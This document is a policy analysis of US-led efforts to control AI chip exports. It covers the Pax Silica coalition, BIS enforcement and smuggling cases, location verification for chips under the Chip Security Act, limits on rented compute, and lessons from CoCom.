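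Much of the opposition is about land. The state agency in charge of New Clark City describes the site as public land outside recognised ancestral domains, but Ayta residents say their families have lived and farmed there for generations, and they fear being displaced. The Filipino Post's *Manila’s High-Tech Plans Spark Land Rights Battle* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch shares this fear and is concerned that small farmers could be displaced too. The government expects the effect on the Ayta to be minimal, according to Radio Free Asia's *Residents say Philippines’ Pax Silica Hub will force them off their ancestral land* (2026).

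Other critics object to the bargain itself. CEC Phils' *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026), a policy brief by an environmental group, argues that the Philippines would remain a supplier of resources and industrial sites while foreign companies and well-connected local businesses took much of the value. It calls for an assessment of the whole supply chain, including mines and power plants outside the zone.

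Protests grew before President Trump's visit in November. *Why Donald Trump's AI Pax Silica Project Prompted Protests in Philippines* (Giella, 2026) cites reports that police arrested more than 300 people on the 15th as they prepared to march to a regional summit. The Philippine government still expected to sign a framework agreement with Washington by the end of the year. The protests have not changed its policy, but a later government could find the hub hard to defend if the jobs don't arrive.

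### Does access buy alignment?

Supporters of generous access to American chips argue that countries which build on them will follow American rules to keep their supply. Critics of making countries choose sides argue that pressure gives buyers a reason to find Chinese suppliers. Both arguments can be right, since a country can accept conditions on particular chips and still refuse to give up its relations with China. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, expects most states to manage their dependence on both powers instead of choosing one.

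Forcing neutral countries to pick one side would increase American sales only if the countries that picked the United States accounted for a larger share of the group's AI spending than American firms already receive. If neutral countries spend 70% of their AI budgets on American products and 30% on Chinese ones, for example, that threshold is 70%. The larger the current American share, the less American firms can gain from a forced choice and the more they can lose. One American firm already dominates the market for AI chips, so there is little left to gain there. A government might accept lower sales for better security, but that would make sense only if forcing a choice brought a security benefit that conditions on the chips themselves could not.

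Withholding American chips risks pushing buyers towards Chinese ones, but China's limited supply reduces that risk. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 of Huawei's AI processors by 2026, then withdrew the remarks the next day. Those 3,000 processors would have been a small fraction of the 50,000 H100s that Malaysia could have imported under the old cap. If Chinese chipmakers increase production, threats to withhold American chips will probably become less effective.

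Chinese AI models are much easier to obtain. Developers in neutral countries can download many of them and run them on American chips, and a rule against joining WAICO would not stop this. Chinese supply isn't guaranteed either. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models.

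## How are the rules enforced after goods leave the factory?

Even if a government accepts strict conditions on American chips, they have little effect unless someone checks where the chips end up. Trade officials call it diversion when controlled goods are passed on to a forbidden buyer, usually through a third country. Manufacturers, resellers, customs services, data-centre owners and a small number of inspectors all help prevent diversion, but most of them see only documents.

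### One server's journey

Suppose an American company builds a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to a data centre in Malaysia. Until recently the sale would probably not have needed a US licence. That changed with the American rule of 19 November 2026, which Morrison Foerster says requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. If the final user has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter generally needs no licence but must report the sale.

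For other buyers, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each make their own recommendation, and disagreements go to a dispute procedure. Officials can also check on the buyer before they decide. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that the other departments could not easily see everything BIS knew about an application, and that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

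The server maker must also screen its customer by checking the distributor, and any later buyer it knows of, against the Entity List and other government lists. US rules count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller can't escape liability by ignoring obvious warning signs. Screening gets harder with each resale. Nvidia may never deal with the data centre directly and has to rely on what server makers and distributors tell it. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company was strengthening its own checks.

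At the border, the American exporter files an electronic declaration that describes the goods and names the recipient. The distributor files another in Singapore. To detect a false statement about the final destination, someone has to compare it with records from the country where the server was supposed to arrive.

After delivery, BIS can carry out a post-shipment verification, in which an official visits the site to check that the goods are there and how the owner is using them. The inspector can check a random sample instead of every machine. If an operator has secretly passed on 10% of its servers and the inspector asks to see 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If only 2% are missing, the chance falls to 33%. The main difficulty is getting to enough sites. Inspectors also need permission to enter, and they can confirm only where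 the servers are that day. Location verification, which the next section covers, is meant to fill the gap between visits.

If investigators find a violation, BIS can fine the company up to twice the value of a large illegal sale. Criminal offenders face up to 20 years in prison. If smugglers make a profit of m times the value of the goods when undetected, and are fined twice the value of the goods when caught, smuggling is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below m/(m + 2). For a profit of 50%, that threshold is 20%. A shell company with no assets won't pay the fine, so its owners have more to fear from prison, if the authorities can reach them.

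### How many people do the checking?

BIS had 25 enforcement officials posted abroad in July 2026 to cover the whole world. A year earlier it had 12, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Kessler, the head of the bureau, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for the year.

The enforcement agents are overloaded. Each handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). An agent who works 220 days a year could spend about five days on each case or lead.

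Licensing staff has grown even less. GAO found that the unit reviewing applications had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while enforcement positions grew from 171 to 247. The licensing unit must now also handle applications for five more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) asks whether the bureau can enforce the new requirement and how it chose the countries.

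Congress gave the bureau $235 million for the 2026 budget year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. The bureau had asked for $303 million. For 2027 it wants $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The enforcement unit would grow to 669 positions, and the number of officials abroad would rise to 65. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

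Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would little more than double its staff. How large the unit needs to be is hard to judge. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one for the whole bureau in 2016.

The bureau has relied more on penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler's figures. A few large settlements can produce a jump like that, so the total is weak evidence of how much smuggling has stopped.

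Companies are getting less help with following the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as engaging less with industry. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026), staff turnover and a government shutdown also slowed licensing. High fines give companies a reason to screen buyers carefully, but they are less effective with small distributors that don't know which warning signs to look for.

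### How many chips reach China illegally?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because it rests on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals. The median is almost three times the AI Diffusion Framework's ordinary cap for a middle-tier country.

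The Financial Times concluded in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. At an illustrative price of $500,000 for an eight-chip server, this is 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. At that rate, smugglers would move 64,000 chips a year, which is within the think tank's range. The newspaper's figure is a minimum because reporters can count only the deals they find.

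US prosecutors also put the value of smuggled chips in the billions of dollars. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said they had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. The *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026), in which the advocacy group ARI supports a larger budget for BIS, says the chips often move through shell companies and intermediaries in places with limited enforcement. The letter takes the amount smuggled from the Justice Department's cases, so it isn't a separate estimate.

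Criminal charges are a poor basis for estimating the total. They leave out schemes that investigators missed, and the dollar values can include shipments that officers stopped. The charges may also fail in court.

In October 2025, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, a position the guilty pleas made hard to defend.

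The table separates what companies or defendants have settled or admitted from what the authorities still have to prove. Kessler told Congress about the three corporate settlements and the server indictment.

| Case | Subject | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment | Settled for $252 million |
| Cadence Design Systems | Illegal export of chip-design software | $95 million administrative penalty |
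| Bosch | Microelectronics and car software diverted to a company on the Entity List | Settled for $36 million |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Three people accused of diverting servers through South-East Asia | Multi-billion-dollar scheme, as alleged | Indicted |
| Server purchases in Singapore | Alleged false statements to suppliers, and money laundering | Five people and six companies charged |
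| Megaspeed | Suspected diversion of Nvidia chips | Under investigation in both countries |

The three corporate penalties involved tools, software and electronics, not AI chips. Large companies with American operations have records to search and money to pay fines, which makes them easier to punish than a network of small resellers.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore that bought Nvidia hardware. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month.

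Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them onto the local market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations, but they have not announced a finding.

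On 24 June 2025, BIS officials inspected Megaspeed with its chief executive, Alice Huang, present. Singapore's police questioned her the same day and took her passport. In February 2026 the police concluded there was not enough evidence that she had committed offences over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back to Singapore.

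Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began. In the United States, the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), which reported no known charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

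Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) carried a Reuters report that some US authorities suspect Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify the spying allegations, and Beijing rejects them. Singapore did not investigate Huang for espionage.

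The case became political in November. Shepardson and Freifeld write that the controversy gave momentum to three chip measures in the defence bill, one of which would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling.

### Why subsidiaries defeat lists of names

Under the traditional reading of the Entity List, restrictions applied to a listed company but not automatically to companies it owned. A listed company could therefore order goods through an unlisted subsidiary. Officials could list the subsidiary too, but they first had to find it and get several departments to agree, which usually takes much longer than setting up another company.

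The affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, was meant to remove this advantage. It extended the limits to any company that one or more listed parties owned by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The rule added listed parties' stakes together, so a buyer was covered if one listed firm owned 30% of it and another owned 25%. It also applied through chains of ownership. If a listed firm owned 60% of a holding company that owned 60% of a buyer, the buyer was covered, although the listed firm's economic share was only 36%.

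The rule moved much of the work from officials to exporters. If an exporter knew that a customer had a listed owner, it had to find out the size of the owner's stake, and it needed a licence if it could not. Stakes are difficult to determine where company registers are incomplete or owners use nominees.

The rule applied for only about six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. Days before the year ended, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the extra two months, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the truce. The rule will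 take effect again in January unless BIS acts.

The suspension matters less for the best AI chips than for other goods, because the United States already controls exports of those chips to every buyer in China, regardless of who owns the buyer. Ownership matters more for ordinary chipmaking tools, parts and software, which many unlisted Chinese companies can still buy.

Even if the rule were in force, listed firms could avoid it by keeping their combined stake in a company at 49%, or by using a friendly company in which they own nothing. Lowering the threshold to 25% would catch more of these arrangements, but it would also affect ordinary companies with a listed minority shareholder, and exporters would have to trace more owners. A country-wide control would also miss a buyer abroad that hid who it worked for.

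### Pax Pass and the Panama project

Members of Pax Silica are also considering how to move trustworthy cargo faster, so that officials can spend more time on the rest. Jacob Helberg announced a platform called Pax Pass at the June 2026 summit. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) describes it as a system that would verify cargo, assess its risk with AI and process approved shipments faster. It would start in Panama, with $50 million in American aid.

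In August, the State Department sought applications for a cargo-checking project called the Silicon Highway, which appears to be the system behind Pax Pass. The department presented its programme mainly as a way to speed up trade with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

The platform would use cryptographic verification, in which a shipper typically puts a digital signature on a description of its cargo. Anyone along the route can then confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature can't show that the description was true, so someone still has to check the description against the goods.

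Applicants for the project's funding had eight days to respond, and up to three could receive awards. The $50 million would have to cover both the pilot and any expansion to other countries. In mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm an award or the start of operations.

The outlet also asks who would see the platform's data, which would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. A leak could reveal a company's customers and suppliers to competitors. The State Department has set no preferred technical standard, so a system that works in Panama may not be compatible with another country's customs software.

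A company that the AI wrongly flags needs a way to correct the mistake. Suppose one in 1,000 shipments is bound for a forbidden buyer, and the AI flags 90% of those and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 shipments, it would flag 90 forbidden ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the flagged shipments would be legitimate. It would also miss ten forbidden shipments, some of which might get faster treatment. Customs officers would keep the legal power to decide, but they would need time to check what the score is based on.

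Panama is also an odd place for the pilot, because the diversion that prosecutors describe runs through South-East Asia. The pilot could show whether the technology works, but it won't do much about diversion through South-East Asia unless governments there adopt the technology.

### What partners can add

BIS has no police powers in Singapore. It described its check at Megaspeed as a joint one with local law enforcement, while Singapore calls it a voluntary check by BIS. Singapore's police could hold a witness's passport, but American inspectors could not. Joint inspections therefore give the visiting agency better access and the host government better evidence, if the two plan the visit together.

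Singapore says it had already been investigating Megaspeed for more than four months when it learned of the American interest in the company, only on the day of the inspection. In July 2025 it then asked US authorities for help in obtaining information from Supermicro, the American server supplier, and it repeated the request several times from September. It says it has received little information or assistance.

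Countries could detect some diversion earlier by exchanging routine trade records. Suppose US records show 500 servers leaving for Malaysia, Singapore's show 500 passing through, and Malaysia's show 300 arriving. The countries would discover that 200 servers were missing only by comparing their records, since none would look suspicious alone. Malaysia's permits for exporting American AI chips could add a record of what leaves the country.

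Governments have good reason to be careful about sharing these records, which contain business secrets that a partner might use to help its own companies. Singapore also insists on conducting its investigations independently. Sharing only serial numbers, dates and destinations would reveal less than sharing prices and contracts as well.

Penalties also differ. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have relied on laws against fraud and money laundering. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual And Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced the most recent charges, for money laundering, on 13 November. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as American export offences. But a company that sent chips on to China without lying to anyone in Singapore might break only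 American law.

Other governments have their own controls. In the Netherlands, the foreign ministry decides on licences and a specialist customs team enforces them. Japan's economy ministry licenses exports and publishes a list of foreign organisations that sellers should treat with caution. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. Much less is public about these governments' inspectors and cases than about those of BIS, so it is hard to judge how often they check goods after delivery.

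A coalition could agree to treat the same diversion as an offence in every member country, with similar fines. If one member's fine were only half the value of the goods, a smuggler making a 50% profit would expect to gain there unless the chance of detection reached 50%, compared with 20% under the maximum American fine. Smugglers can choose where to set up a company, so the weakest member's penalties affect every member. The Pax Silica Declaration mentions coordinating enforcement but sets no common offence or fine, and Singapore and the United States have so far agreed only to continue discussing Megaspeed.

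## Can chips be made to prove where they are and who uses them?

Smugglers may be able to fool an inspector who visits a data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after sending the real ones to China. A working chip can answer a signal with a secret code stored inside it, which a dummy can't do. Location verification uses that answer, and the time it takes to arrive, to narrow down where the chip could be.

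### Timing a reply

The method needs a trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its own cryptographic key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, to be sure that the answer came from that chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

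Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server sending a signal, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A server in Singapore that gets a reply this fast from a chip registered in Malaysia can confirm that the chip isn't in China, since the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away.

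IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* works through a similar case with real network times. A chip in Tokyo replies to a server in Osaka in about 9.3 milliseconds, which means it is within 933 km of the server. If the owner secretly resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the reply takes about 48.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 4,848 km. That range includes both Japan and China, so the owner can no longer show that the chip is in Japan.

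A smuggler can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but this only widens the circle in which the chip could be. A chip in China could appear to be in Malaysia only if its reply arrived sooner than light could carry it. A slow reply alone is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that signals took about as long between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is around nine times as far from Seoul.

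Systems that try to estimate a chip's exact position are easier to deceive. IAPS cites experiments in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An adversary could also use dark fibre, which is private cable without the usual congestion, to beat an estimate based on ordinary internet speeds, but not a limit based on the speed of light in fibre.

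A very well-equipped smuggler might beat the test with a radio or laser link, whose signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Regulators could base the limit on that speed instead, but the Tokyo chip's limit would then grow to 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. IAPS thinks a test this strict might fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are more than half the time.

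### Keys, firmware and servers

Each chip needs a unique key that its owner can't copy. If a smuggler extracted the key from a chip in China and loaded it into a computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer location checks in the chip's place. Advanced AI chips already contain keys to prove their identity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing hardware.

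Chipmakers would also have to update the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions. An owner might then try to reinstall an older version without the location check. Nvidia's H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is probably too weak and that new chips may be needed. The paper estimates that a system of timed signals would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald estimate that about one year would be enough. The estimates may differ because each expects a different level of security from the first version.

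IAPS estimates that several dozen landmark servers would cover the world, with more of them near China and Russia, where small distances matter. The servers need fast connections and must be well protected, because anyone who takes control of one can report false times. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest figure is about a tenth of the budget of BIS's enforcement unit.

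Officials also need a register of where each chip is supposed to be. Without one, a chip that never answers goes unnoticed.

### What chipmakers have offered

Developers have built a rudimentary form of location verification for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own software, which estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers and will reportedly come first to its Blackwell chips. Because the software is opt-in, smugglers can leave it off, though it suits data-centre owners who want to keep track of their own equipment.

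Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors a bill on chip tracking, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet the bill's requirements. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The two statements are partly compatible, because a company may know how to build a feature that nobody has yet tested at scale against people trying to defeat it.

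### The Chip Security Act

Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had diverted the chip.

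The bill would let the Commerce Department choose periodic on-site audits or statements from companies instead of timed signals, so it could become law without requiring any chip to report its location. The original Senate version also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who admits to having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could know the date and prepare. Rehman also thinks a year is too long given the pace of AI. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* instead recommends letting companies try different methods first and having BIS decide after a test period whether to require a particular one.

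The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The negotiated text released on 8 December included it. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the House Rules Committee would consider the text the next day, before final votes in both chambers. The article does not give the tracking deadline, so the year in the March version may have changed.

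### Objections and replies

The main technical objection is that a determined state could defeat the checks by stealing keys, taking over servers or building faster links. CSET concludes that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It still expects timed signals to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, and judges them cheaper and easier to expand than inspections. Supporters don't claim the system would be unbeatable, and IAPS compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

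Location checks would be more useful against some smugglers than others. Small resellers, who appear in many of the known cases, may lack the skill to extract a key from a chip. A Chinese state laboratory might manage it, but would have to repeat the work for every chip if each key is different. Both could easily move chips before a data centre switches them on, because a chip without power can't respond to a location check.

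CSIS asks whether built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. A buyer may worry that a chip that reports its location could also report what it is computing, or that the United States could switch it off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the timed reply reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it processes. A chip could also delay its replies so that they showed only that it was in a permitted region. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, argues that verification would help American sales because officials could approve more exports without allowing more diversion.

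The fear of a remote switch has some basis. IAPS says regulators might later add "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip that could not prove its location. Checking location with timed signals doesn't require region locking. A written promise to keep the two separate, with outside experts checking the firmware, would answer buyers better than a general assurance.

Chinese officials are unlikely to accept assurances from Washington. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to a news report carried by Harapan Daily (*U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*). Those were separate devices used to build criminal cases, and police have long used them to track other controlled goods,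 such as aircraft parts. Still, secret trackers make it harder to persuade a foreign buyer that an official tracking feature does only what its maker describes. When the Senate moved to include the bill and two others in its defence bill in July 2026, China's embassy accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

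A firmware update could add the check to some chips already sold, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. The House text would cover later re-exports and transfers, but it would miss resales made in secret. For older chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This needs no new firmware and adds little to a data centre's normal work, since one study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips found that operators already replaced about 0.45% of them a year. None of these methods would recover chips that have already reached China.

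### Rented compute

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A processor in Singapore would pass every location check whether it was running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

The American licence rule of November 2026 applies to data centres with Chinese customers. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule sets the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), the capacity of about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. That is low enough to affect any serious attempt to train a frontier model in a single place.

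According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that work together over a network. It also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so the details may change.

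The rule controls the movement of chips, and renting them out becomes a problem because of their intended use or a change in that use. This leaves a gap inside the United States, where a company can install chips without exporting them. CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* (2026) reports that Senator Cotton asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in December to close the gap. Cotton wrote to the Treasury because it and the National Security Council, not BIS, had led the writing of the rule.

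Several proposals would extend the law:

- The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to advanced chips where it poses a risk to national security or foreign policy.
- The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).
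- The defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, according to McGuire, whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite. A requirement in law would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than the present rule.

There is no reliable public figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS did not give one when it announced the rule. Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls could double the American lead in compute in 2027, but the estimate combines limits on remote access with action on smuggling and an end to H200 sales, so it doesn't show how much renting contributes. The licence applications due by February could give officials their first good count, if providers comply.

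### How cloud providers would check their customers

Banks already have to identify their customers, and cloud providers could do much the same. A provider would first collect the customer's registration number, the names of its directors and owners, each owner's share, and the intended use of the chips. It would then trace ownership to the ultimate parent and compare the names with government lists. Finally, it would check whether the order made sense for the business. An order for thousands of processors from a small biology laboratory, for example, would deserve a closer look.

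A front company with a convincing business could pass all of these checks, and a genuine customer could resell its access. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose audits of how much compute each customer receives. The provider would multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the seconds in use and the average share of that speed they reached. Auditors could do this from billing records and usage data without seeing the customer's models.

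Tracking a customer's total use can reveal large amounts of computing that a limit on capacity misses. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the American limit, but gets as much work from them as it would from 8,400 in a month. It would still wait longer for a finished model, which matters if the limit is meant to cause delay.

### What a coalition would have to agree

The United States could introduce much of the location system alone, because American companies design most advanced AI chips and the chips run those companies' firmware wherever they are. It would need partners when a chip fails the location test or stops responding, because someone then has to inspect the site in person. Members would have to agree on how long a chip may go without responding, who inspects the site and how soon, and whether one government must accept another's test results.

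They would also have to decide who runs the servers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in finding few problems, and other governments may not want BIS to hold a register of every advanced chip in their countries. CSET recommends that BIS certify a trusted third party to run the servers. A coalition could certify that operator jointly and let each member see only the chips on its own territory unless one fails a check. CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for reporting misplaced chips, so that the duty isn't lost when the chips change hands.

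Verifying a chip's location would be harder for members near an excluded country. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A server in Gdansk would need a reply from a chip in under one millisecond to show that the chip was not across the border. These members would need more servers or more inspections.

For rented compute, members would most need to agree on who counts as an excluded customer. If one member looked at the customer's ultimate parent and another only at the company that signed the contract, a Chinese firm could rent through a subsidiary in the second country. The United States can prevent some of this by attaching conditions to its chips, but a foreign provider's own government is better placed to check the provider's records.

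Members would also need to count a customer's use across providers. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres and have 3,500 in total without any of them exceeding the American limit. It would struggle to train one large model across all five sites, but could easily use the chips to serve a finished model to the public. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. Across borders, this would require governments to agree which customer details companies may exchange, and to stop competitors from using that information to win business.

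The Emirati company G42 has announced a framework intended to show how customers use American chips across Pax Silica countries. It could be a starting point, but G42 is a large buyer of those chips, so other members would have good reason to want an independent auditor.

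## What did the coalitions against the Soviet Union and Russia achieve?

Western governments have twice built large coalitions to keep advanced technology from Moscow. CoCom restricted trade with the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and about 40 governments have restricted sales to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Banned goods got through both times, so how well the coalitions worked depends on how many arrived, what they cost and how much the goods that didn't arrive mattered.

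### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, met in Paris and had no founding treaty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls it a gentlemen's understanding among the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had fewer members at first; Lewis (1990), in *COCOM*, writes that the United States and seven western European countries set it up.

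NATO planned to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger forces with better weapons. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that this strategy also required the allies to control civilian goods with military uses, since machine tools and electronics could improve Soviet weapons.

CoCom members kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use goods. A West German company that wanted to sell a listed computer to a Soviet factory applied to its own government. If that government favoured the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, which any other member could veto. No member of the Wassenaar Arrangement has such a veto over other members' sales today.

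CoCom's decisions were all unanimous and none was binding, according to a declassified CIA paper on the committee. One member's objection could therefore block a new control, and a government that ignored CoCom broke no law. The committee had 14 staff in the 1980s and no power to punish anyone.

Members used the exceptions regularly. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment tallied them in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), with a separate count for computers. The lists also gradually loosened until 1979. The CIA paper gives three reasons: Soviet factories had learned to make some of the goods, members wanted the trade that détente offered, and suppliers outside CoCom had begun to sell many of the same items.

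The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 reversed the trend. The US National Academies reported in 1987 that the United States had persuaded its partners to stop approving exceptions to CoCom's general embargo for exports to the Soviet Union.

Neutral countries were a problem from the beginning because a Soviet buyer could order through Vienna or Zurich. Switzerland refused to join CoCom but quietly agreed in 1951 to limit its strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom members also used certificates in which the importing country's government confirmed that a buyer would not re-export the goods without permission. The exporting government could later ask for proof of delivery.

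In 1985 the US Congress made countries outside CoCom eligible for the same licensing treatment as members if they adopted comparable controls. The current licence exception for countries with matching controls on quantum computers and similar goods works in much the same way.

### How far behind were Soviet chips?

Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, but Soviet industry could not keep up in quantity or quality. One early CIA assessment put Soviet computers at least a design generation behind American ones. Soviet planners were counting on a machine that would copy one American factories had mastered in 1964.

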